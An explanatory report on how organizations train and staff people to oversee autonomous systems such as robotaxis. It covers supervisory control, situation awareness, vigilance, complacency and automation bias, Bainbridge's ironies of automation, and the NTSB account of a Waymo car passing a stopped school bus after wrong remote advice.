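# Preparing People to Oversee Autonomous Systems: Training, Situational Understanding and Workload

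## What does overseeing an autonomous system involve?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for long stretches without a person directing each move. Examples include robotaxis, patrol drones, ships that hold their own course, and software agents that process invoices. Organizations that run these systems still assign people to supervise them while they run and to intervene when needed. These people are operators, whatever their job titles. Pilots have supervised autopilots for decades, and control-room crews have done the same for power stations and chemical plants.

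Whether an operator intervenes well and in time depends partly on the operator and partly on organizational readiness, which means having the trained people, staffing, tools, authority and procedures that let operators do so.

### A shift at the desk

Pony.ai, a Chinese company, runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat and employs a team of operators in an office. Wong interviewed several of them, most under pseudonyms, for *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. On a typical day, the operator Lan Zhi may call a passenger because a cabin sensor has detected an unfastened seat belt, then contact another about forgotten earphones. When a car reaches a temporary road closure where a traffic officer is turning vehicles away, Lan looks at the scene on her screen and sends guidance to take another route, and the car's software plans and drives the detour. If a car detects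 an ambulance behind it and proposes to move aside, she judges whether the plan is sensible.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving that person steers and brakes.

Some shifts are very different. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, the emergency fallback systems in Pony.ai's cars pulled them over to the side of the road. Lan's colleague Yu Fei spent several hours checking on her screens that each car had stopped safely and phoning the people still inside.

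A storm like that can take a car outside its operating conditions, which are the places, weather, traffic, tasks and inputs for which the developer built and tested the system. (In driving, engineers call this the operational design domain.) The storm also raises the operator's workload, the demand that tasks place on a person's attention and time. A job can tax the eyes, ears, speech, hands or thinking, and an operator may have spare capacity in one of these and none in another. Workload can also be too low, because someone who has had nothing to do for two hours is less able to notice a problem.

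### Supervisory control, and who has to notice

In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed a general account of such work, which he called supervisory control. The machine performs the task, and a person sets goals, monitors and steps in. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) for the US National Research Council, describes supervisory control as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. This description fits Lan's desk, an airliner's cockpit and a chemical plant, but it doesn't specify what happens when the operator does nothing, which matters a great deal in practice.

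In the tightest form of oversight, the system proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it. For example, an AI agent may not be allowed to send an email until someone clicks "yes". If the operator does nothing, the system doesn't act, which is safe wherever waiting does no harm. Requiring approval slows the system down, and an operator who receives hundreds of proposals a day may stop reading them.

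Alternatively, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Pony.ai tested its cars this way, with a safety operator on board. Sun Jian, who did that job from 2021, told Wong that a car might need five or six takeovers a day at the time. If the operator does nothing, the system carries on even when it is wrong, so stopping a mistake depends on the operator noticing it.

In other systems, the person responds only when the system asks for help. Agents at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They reply to particular requests, and the car's software can use or reject the reply. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, far too many to watch in the way a safety operator watches one. The software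 therefore has to detect when help is needed. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it was time to ask for help.

Real operations mix these arrangements. In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) drew on visits to operations centers for the research organization MITRE. They found that some cars offer options for the operator to approve, while others need the operator to supply the answer, for instance by drawing a path around a double-parked van. Operators can also step in unprompted to order a stop or close an area to the fleet. Some centers assign each operator a fixed set of vehicles, and others put operators in a queue for the next request. Fixed assignment means someone is watching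 every car but needs more staff, while a queue lets fewer people serve a larger fleet but with less monitoring.

Companies whose remote operators assist on request stress that the car stays in control. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if no operator responds, for example by pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to questions about remote assistance that US Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, rejects the inference that such operators have no part in safety, and at least one incident supports him. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), citing federal investigators, reports that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote operator.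 The software could have rejected the advice but did not, and an operator whose advice a car follows is in practice doing part of the driving.

### Situation awareness

An operator has to know what is going on in order to intervene sensibly. This knowledge is called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

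A driver on a street of parked cars sees that a car ahead has its front wheels turned outward and that its brake lights have just gone off. Noticing these cues is perception. She understands them to mean that the other driver is about to pull out. She then projects that the car will be in her lane within a couple of seconds, so she lifts her foot from the accelerator. A driver who saw the wheels but inferred nothing from them would reach only the first level, perception, and would be startled when the car pulled out.

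Air traffic controllers move up through the same levels of awareness when they keep aircraft apart, and accurate projection is the mark of an expert, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023). Every action changes the situation, so operators have to keep updating their awareness of it.

Unlike the driver in the example, who has been looking at that street for some time, a remote operator who takes the next request from a queue must build all three levels from a screen. Waymo gives its agents live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and lets them rewind the footage (Waymo, 2024). One kind of request is to identify which lane is closed by traffic cones in an unusual layout. The agent can easily see the cones, but must also work out what the road crew meant by them and whether the lane that looks open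 will stay open farther on.

To get from the first level to the third, an operator needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, an operator sees a large crowd gathering for an event and realizes that the cellular network there may become unreliable, which would weaken the link to any car in the area. She can have the area closed to the fleet before any car is in difficulty.

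### Four steps and one clock

Awareness is of use only if it arrives in time. An intervention runs through four steps: the operator notices that something needs attention, understands the situation, decides what to do, and acts. Each step waits for the one before it, so their times add up, and the sum has to fit into the time before harm is done:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available

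Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vehicle alerts its operator 10 seconds before it reaches a hazard. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the alert, 4 to understand the scene, 2 to decide and 2 to enter the command. No single step looks slow, but together they take 11 seconds, so her command takes effect one second after the vehicle reaches the hazard.

Saving exactly one second would not be enough either, because some people take longer to intervene than others. If the median intervention takes 10 seconds, about half of interventions will come too late, so the time budget needs a margin.

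Koopman thinks ten seconds, which he calls an "oft-quoted" figure for human response, may be enough for a person who is mentally ready and has an empty highway ahead. If the car requests help because the scene ahead has turned chaotic, he would expect the person to need perhaps 45 seconds or a minute. These are one engineer's estimates, not measurements, but if they are even roughly right, no remote person can respond in time to a hazard a few seconds away. The companies do not really dispute this. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the car handles collision avoidance and that requests to agents serve other purposes.

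So the organization also has to increase the time available, the right-hand side of the inequality. The simplest way is to have the car stop before it requests help, which was the usual practice when Rudin and colleagues did their review. This gives the operator minutes instead of seconds, but it leaves the car standing in the road, where it may block a fire engine. A truck at highway speed cannot safely do the same. For such cases, Rudin and colleagues suggest that the vehicle slow down gradually while the operator assesses the situation, and pull over if the operator doesn't respond. An earlier alert also gives the operator more time, but the further ahead the software has to predict, the more of its alerts will be false.

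### What shortens each step

How quickly operators notice a request depends heavily on staffing, because each request waits in a queue until someone is free. Koopman is particularly worried about surges, when a power cut or an earthquake sends requests from much of the fleet at once. Reducing distractions also helps. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, and Aurora restricts idle conversation.

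Good screen design and local knowledge shorten the second step. Rudin and colleagues recommend putting the essential information in a single window, with a message that describes the problem, so that the operator does not have to search through menus. They also want operators to know the streets they cover. At Pony.ai, Yu Fei drew maps to memorize the roads and pickup points. With a written log and a briefing from the outgoing shift, the next shift does not have to rediscover the same roadworks.

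The organization can support deciding with written procedures and clear authority. In an airliner, a fault message brings up the matching checklist, and Rudin and colleagues suggest the same for remote assistance. Authority is easier to overlook. If an operator must find a supervisor before closing a street to the fleet, the supervisor has to go through the four steps as well.

How quickly an operator can act depends on the tools. If the software offers the right command, the operator can give it with a click or a short sketch on a map; if it doesn't, the car may wait for a field crew. The display should also show clearly whether the vehicle has accepted the guidance, so that the operator doesn't lose time wondering. Network delay gets much public attention but is usually the smallest part of the delay. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for American centers and 250 for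 those abroad, which makes the slower round trip about half a second.

In the illustrative case, suppose that a clearer message cuts the time needed for understanding from 4 seconds to 2, and that an on-screen checklist cuts the time needed for deciding from 2 seconds to 1. The total falls from 11 seconds to 8, so the operator now has two seconds to spare without being any quicker or cleverer.

### What the organization settles beforehand

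Before an operator starts a shift, her employer has already decided how many colleagues share the work, what training she has had, what her screens show, how long she will work and what she may do without asking. Companies in the same business make different choices. The table shows four companies' own accounts of their choices, taken from their letters to Senator Markey, who was investigating them.

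| Company | Length of shift | Breaks | Can an operator move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and further breaks, away from the workstation | No |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | No |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
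| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, such as 9 PM to 6 AM | Operators can log out when tired | A specialist team can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph; used only in training so far |

Training varies too. Motional, another robotaxi developer, trains new operators for about 60 days. Pony.ai trains them for about a month, and then an experienced colleague supervises them one-on-one for about six months.

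Ranking the companies on this would be rash, because a 12-hour shift with a request every hour may be easier or harder than a short one with a request every minute. The fan-out (the number of systems one operator can supervise without performance falling below a set standard) will also differ between the two. But an operator cannot make up for a company's bad choice of shift length or workload by trying harder. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* that an overseer needs both enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to intervene in it. The organization provides the training and screens that largely produce this knowledge, and the tools and authority that make intervention possible.

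The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, though other legal duties may apply. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote operators step in, and all seven refused to say, so outsiders cannot work out how much operator time these interventions take in total at any of them.

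## Why do skilled people miss failures in reliable systems?

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor starts to fall and the operator does nothing. She may have watched steady gauges for so long that she no longer notices changes. She may have been busy with another job because the automatic controller had always held the pressure. She may have seen the needle move without understanding how the controller was already responding. Or she may have been waiting for an alarm that never sounded.

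These causes often occur together in real incidents, but psychologists have studied them in separate experiments. Distinguishing them is useful because an extra alarm may help an operator whose attention has drifted but do nothing for one who cannot make sense of what she sees.

### Attention fades during a quiet watch

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He built a clock with a blank face and a pointer that moved one step a second. The pointer jumped two steps at once about two dozen times an hour, at irregular intervals. Observers watched it for two hours and responded whenever they saw a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The task took no skill, and anyone paying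 attention could see a double jump, so the observers had not lost eyesight or knowledge.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This slightly overstates the problem, since Mackworth's observers still caught more than 70% of the jumps at the end of their two hours. But they had a signal every few minutes, whereas the operator of a reliable system may wait months for one. Researchers have since found the same decline in people who watch for computer intrusions, supervise partly automated trains and monitor industrial processes.

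One old remedy is to make the operator write down the readings at intervals. Bainbridge dismissed it because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She preferred automatic audible alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system stops working.

### A steady machine gets fewer checks

Complacency means checking a system less often than its true failure rate warrants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) set out to produce it in the laboratory. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

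For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the variable one. The routine's constancy evidently made them worse at checking it, since the constant group included people whose routine always detected a low share of malfunctions.

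When the same researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people detected failures very efficiently however the routine behaved. A simple vigilance account would predict poor detection here too, because people had nothing to do but monitor. Complacency therefore seems to depend on other tasks competing for attention, which people then withdraw from whatever has been reliable lately.

Whether infrequent checking is a mistake depends on how often the machine fails and what else the operator has to do. An operator with three jobs who rarely checks a machine that almost never fails may be dividing her time sensibly, even though she will miss a failure now and then. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people caught, which is more direct evidence of the harm from infrequent checking than evidence that people checked too rarely. But when a routine was constantly unreliable,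 it is hard to see how looking away could have been sensible.

Evidence from driving is less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers looked away from the road markedly more with the automation on, but that the findings overall are mixed. Results on drivers' workload also conflict.

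### Watching is not the same as following

Someone who has watched a system passively can be slow to understand what is happening and take over, even when looking at the right screen at the right moment. This state is called being out of the loop. People who only watch a process don't need to keep predicting what it will do next, whereas people who control it by hand do, because each action depends on the prediction.

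Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a type of computer program, took over varying amounts of the decision-making. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide for themselves, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. People who had kept some part in the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing of information.

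A later, larger comparison, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), split control into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. It defined ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students played a game in which colored boxes moved toward the center of a screen at different speeds, and tried to eliminate as many as they could before the boxes reached it. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so players needed a strategy.

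Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to continue by hand. In the other two, the screen froze at three random moments and the experimenters asked questions to test the student's situation awareness.

Students did best when the computer helped carry out actions and left the strategy to them, and worse when they and the computer generated options jointly. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which also had 30 subjects, found that taking the work of carrying out actions away from people harmed their recovery when the automation failed. The answers about awareness fit the theory less well. In the 1999 results, awareness tended to be higher at the more automated levels, perhaps because a player with less to decide has more time to look around.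 Doing less can free people's attention or let it lapse, and which happens seems to vary with the task.

Automation can also hide the evidence of a failure. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot made up for a failing engine, so the pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned of this problem. A controller that corrects every deviation keeps the readings normal until the trouble is beyond control, so watching the readings more closely does not help.

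She also noted that operators need time to understand what a process is doing before they take control of it. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Operators who must take over within seconds have to act on whatever they can pick up at a glance.

### The machine's answer replaces the check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it against other evidence. Kaber and Endsley describe a case of omission from 1987, when the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet tried to take off from Detroit with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set. The warning system they relied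 on had failed, they did not check the setting by hand, and only one person on board survived.

*Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, describes a test of whether people would have missed such things without automation. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half the students had to spot all 100 events that called for a response themselves. The other half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

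Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six silent events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). (The report's discussion implies 35%, but its averages give 41%.) Both groups had the same instruments and events, so the aid caused the difference. On the six events with a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

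The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. When Skitka asked how often it had announced events, they estimated 81%, but the actual figure was 94%. Excessive trust therefore does not seem to explain their errors. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, which suggests that they had stopped treating the checking as their job.

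This bears on a current dispute about what automation bias is. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses one account based on overtrust and another based on mental shortcuts, in which people use the machine's output instead of working out an answer themselves. Skitka's students fit the shortcut account better, but it cannot be a complete explanation. Later experiments on commission errors found that some people never looked at the contrary evidence, some saw it and discounted it, and some looked at it without taking it in.

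In a second experiment, Skitka tested the obvious remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no difference to either kind of error. Students briefed on the bias itself followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but the briefing had no effect on omissions. That makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives the operator something to doubt. Professionals may respond better than students with a few minutes' practice, but Skitka mentions that airline pilots tested in pairs in a related simulator study also showed the bias.

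### Bainbridge's argument

These experiments show how people fail at the operator's job. In a paper published before most of them, Bainbridge asked why automation creates such a job at all. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate".
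2. What the operator keeps is therefore mostly the abnormal cases. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, and the usual actions may not work.
3. Skill and usable knowledge come from practice, with feedback on the results. The better the machine, the less practice its supervisor gets.
4. So the operator needs more skill than average at the moment when she is likely to have less.

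An organization may not notice the third step for years, because the first supervisors of an automated plant are usually people who once ran it by hand. Bainbridge observed that such plants depended on skills that later generations of supervisors would not have.

A company that installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, using more information and more exact criteria, may still ask an operator to confirm that the decisions are right. The operator can't check each decision in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail over the computer's.

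Operators do not always accept the job of supervising automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She thought supervising was one of the worst kinds of job because it is boring and very responsible, yet gives operators no chance to acquire the abilities the responsibility requires.

The third step is the easiest to challenge, because an employer can supply practice outside the daily work. Bainbridge accepted this and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are less hopeful. They take her idea that a solution can enlarge its own problem and apply it to the remedies human-factors engineers usually prescribe, including training, procedures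 and design.

Some details of Bainbridge's 1983 argument are dated, because computers are now far faster and more dependable. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies to review three fields and found that the ironies had persisted despite these improvements. This is less surprising given that her argument already assumes good machines.

### Does more automation always make failures worse?

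If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve performance when the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that tested for the effect by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

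Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the ranks. A correlation of +1 would mean that scores rose with every step up in automation, and −1 that they fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
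| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24, not statistically significant |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the lumberjack effect. The results on awareness were mixed, with five experiments suggesting a loss, four finding no change and two finding a gain. The pattern was clearer in the six experiments that compared an aid that only gathers and interprets information with one that also chooses the action. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Operators who still have to choose the action apparently stay aware enough of the situation to manage without the aid.

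Rank correlations show the direction of an effect but little about its size, so they can't be used to estimate how many more failures an operator will miss. Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such data could guide the design of complex workplaces, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then looked for the effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with varying degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, though it had been predicted to fall. The expected changes in workload and in the handling of failures did not appear.

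Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested a failure of the automation. The automation was a computerized system that helped crews through their procedures, and it worked throughout, while the fault was in a plant valve. An aid that works properly ought to help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the aid itself fails. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. They added that the crews did report out-of-the-loop problems in their own ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their skeptical conclusion.

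The objection about the valve seems to rule out reading the nuclear study as a refutation. It does not supply the missing evidence for the other side, however, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for complex real work. An organization can reasonably expect its operators to do worse when a highly automated system fails than when a less automated one does, but the experiments do not show how much worse a trained crew would do in its own control room.

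### A worse backup in a safer system

Even if the lumberjack effect holds everywhere, it does not follow that an organization should want less reliable machines. What reaches the public is the failures that nobody catches:

missed failures per hour = failures per hour × share of failures the operator misses

All the figures in the next table are illustrative.

| System | Failures | Share missed | Missed failures |
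|---|---|---|---|
| Older, with an alert operator | 1 per 100 hours | 10% | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Newer, with a less alert operator | 1 per 10,000 hours | 50% | 1 per 20,000 hours |
| Newer, with an operator who catches nothing | 1 per 10,000 hours | 100% | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Newer, if it really fails more often than believed | 1 per 400 hours | 50% | 1 per 800 hours |

The operator of the newer system misses five times the share of failures, but the system still lets through only a twentieth as many as the older one. Even if the operator missed every failure, the newer system would let through only a tenth as many. The share missed can rise at most tenfold, from 10% to 100%, so any system that fails less than a tenth as often as the older one will let fewer failures through.

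Skitka's experiment shows the same thing with real people. Despite their omissions, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

But that total counts every event equally. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. If errors on those 12 events had done twice as much damage as errors on the others, the aid would have made the overall result slightly worse.

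The reply to Bainbridge fails in the same way when rare failures do much more harm. In the illustrative case, the two systems break even when a missed failure costs 20 times as much in the newer one. Suppose it costs $1,000 in the older system and $50,000 in the newer one, perhaps because the company now trusts the newer system at highway speed. Missed failures then cost $1 an hour in the older system and $2.50 in the newer one. Bainbridge's second step gives a reason to expect something like this, since engineers remove the easy failures first. And where a single failure would be intolerable, an average cost per hour is the wrong measure. Bainbridge held that when failures are too fast for any operator, the response must be automatic and reliable. If it cannot be, and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she held that nobody should build the process.

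A larger fleet can also cancel the safety gain. A hundred of the older vehicles, running ten hours a day, produce one missed failure a day, while three thousand of the newer ones produce one and a half. Each trip is much safer, but the city has more incidents. Several incidents may also happen at the same time if one software fault or storm affects the whole fleet, which an average rate does not show.

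The table's last row shows what happens if the company is wrong about the failure rate. A rate of one in 10,000 hours is hard to establish. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, then after a run without failures, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about three divided by the number of hours run. The company would therefore need about 30,000 failure-free hours to support its claim. After only 1,200, the true rate could still be as high as one in 400 hours, which would make the newer system worse than the older one. Hours logged within the operating conditions are also weak evidence of the failure rate outside them.

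A company can also go wrong by assuming that the operator will still miss only 10% of failures, as she did with the older system. Its planners will then expect one missed failure per 100,000 hours from the newer system and get five times as many. They may have approved higher speeds or fewer staff based on the lower estimate.

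## What must an operator understand at the moment of intervening?

An operator who has noticed a problem still has to choose an action that will help. To do that, she needs a mental model of how the machine generally behaves, built over months, and an understanding of its current situation, which she may have only seconds to form.

An operator can read the road correctly and still be wrong about what the car will do. In the fall of 2025, someone watching a Waymo car stop for a school bus could have clearly seen the flashing lights and extended stop arm, yet wrongly expected the car to stay put. Some of the cars set off again while the signals were still on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. An operator may also know exactly what the car will do with each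 possible answer but misread the lights on the bus. A sharper camera would help with that misreading, but it wouldn't correct a false expectation about the car.

### What a mental model contains

The operator needs to know what the machine can sense. Waymo's agents can check this by comparing the camera video with the software's 3D picture. If a cyclist appears in the video but not in the 3D picture, the car may not be taking the cyclist into account.

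An operator also needs to know what the software is designed to achieve, because two reasonable aims can conflict. Waymo's cars had a feature for not holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that was yielding to a stopped bus could drive on because the software determined that it was in the bus's way. The feature already existed, but it produced this behavior only after a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. An operator whose mental model was accurate that August had an outdated one by late September. Waymo then changed the behavior again with an update that reached the whole fleet by November 17. Operators therefore need to hear about each release that changes what the machine does, even if their screens look the same.

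Many machines have several modes, and the operator has to know which one is active. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, reproduce a scale of control levels for uncrewed vessels. Under "directed" control, the ship's software suggests an action and waits for permission. Under "delegated" control, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time. A ship may switch between levels during one voyage. An operator who mistakes delegated control for directed control will think her silence withholds permission, when it actually lets the ship proceed.

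An agent equally needs to know what the car does with her advice. In its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that its software rejects unsafe path suggestions, and cited a video of a car delaying a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. An agent who knows this may reasonably expect the car to catch her mistakes, but the safeguard is likely to be weaker for questions of fact. The car can compare a proposed path with what its sensors detect. When it sends a question about a bus's lights, its sensors have presumably not settled the matter, so it has less to check her answer against.

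Finally, the operator must know what the machine does when it stops or loses contact. If a Waymo car loses its link to remote assistance, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Tesla lets an operator start driving a car directly only when it is stationary and the system has checked the connection. An operator who mixed up these rules might wait for a car to stop when it was going to keep driving, or try to move one that would not accept her command.

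Stopping can also cause harm. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). An operator in that position has to know quickly whether she can move the car from her desk, because if she can't, she needs to tell the people on the street immediately.

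### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two lanes each way, a turn lane and no divider, and the weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, gives these events:

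1. A Waymo car with nobody inside, heading east in the left lane, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the right eastbound lane.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
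6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and five of them had human drivers.

NTSB has established that the agent's answer was wrong and that the car moved off after receiving it. It has not determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates NTSB's findings. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but NTSB gives no reason for the question.

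NTSB also has not described what the agent saw. The lights may have been small, washed out or hidden on the screen. They were strobing, so a brief glance could have fallen between flashes. The agent may have seen other vehicles driving past and inferred that the bus was not requiring traffic to stop, or may have seen everything correctly and pressed the wrong button.

The prompt also combines two questions, so an investigator reading the log could not tell whether the agent's "No" meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

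NTSB has also not published how long the agent took, how old the video was or what training the agent had. Ordinary network delay seems an unlikely cause. The bus stood there long enough for several vehicles to pass it, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same lights. That doesn't rule out a frozen or badly degraded feed. Time pressure may also have contributed, since Waymo scores its agents on handling time as well as correctness, but nobody has shown that it did.

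Later news has not settled any of this. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix from the previous fall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry will look for the causes of the later incidents, which NHTSA has not attributed to remote agents. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

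The January incident shows that the software's caution and the agent's advice can fail together. The car had correctly stopped on its own, and it would have needed no advice if it had waited until the bus pulled in its stop arms.

### What distance removes

A driver at the scene would have had more to judge by than the lights. She might have heard the bus's engine idling, seen children on the sidewalk out of the corner of her eye and leaned forward to see past another car. Tener and Lanir interviewed people who work on the remote operation of vehicles for *Driving from a Distance* (2022) and identified difficulties including the lack of physical sensation and sound, restricted visibility and poor video.

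Some of these losses are design choices. Motional gives its remote agents feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but no audio or video from the cabin, partly to protect passengers' privacy. Tesla's operators can talk with a passenger who asks for help. If a passenger shouted that there was a child behind the car, a Tesla operator would hear it, but a Motional agent might not.

Distance also makes information late. An operator's answer rests on the last thing she looked at, and by the time the answer takes effect that view has aged:

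age of the view = delay to the operator + time since she last looked + delay back to the vehicle

Motional reports an average delay of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 milliseconds from operator to vehicle. If an operator looked away from the video 2 seconds before clicking, her answer would be based on a view of the street about 2.4 seconds old when it reached the vehicle. A car moving at 35 mph covers roughly 120 feet in that time. Most of the delay in this example comes from the operator, so a faster network would barely shorten it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

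Researchers at the University of Southampton have studied the same losses in control rooms for ships and drones. Although ships move slowly, a heavy ship also responds slowly, so its remote operator has to make navigational decisions earlier and may be relying on sensor data that arrives late. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on the technology.

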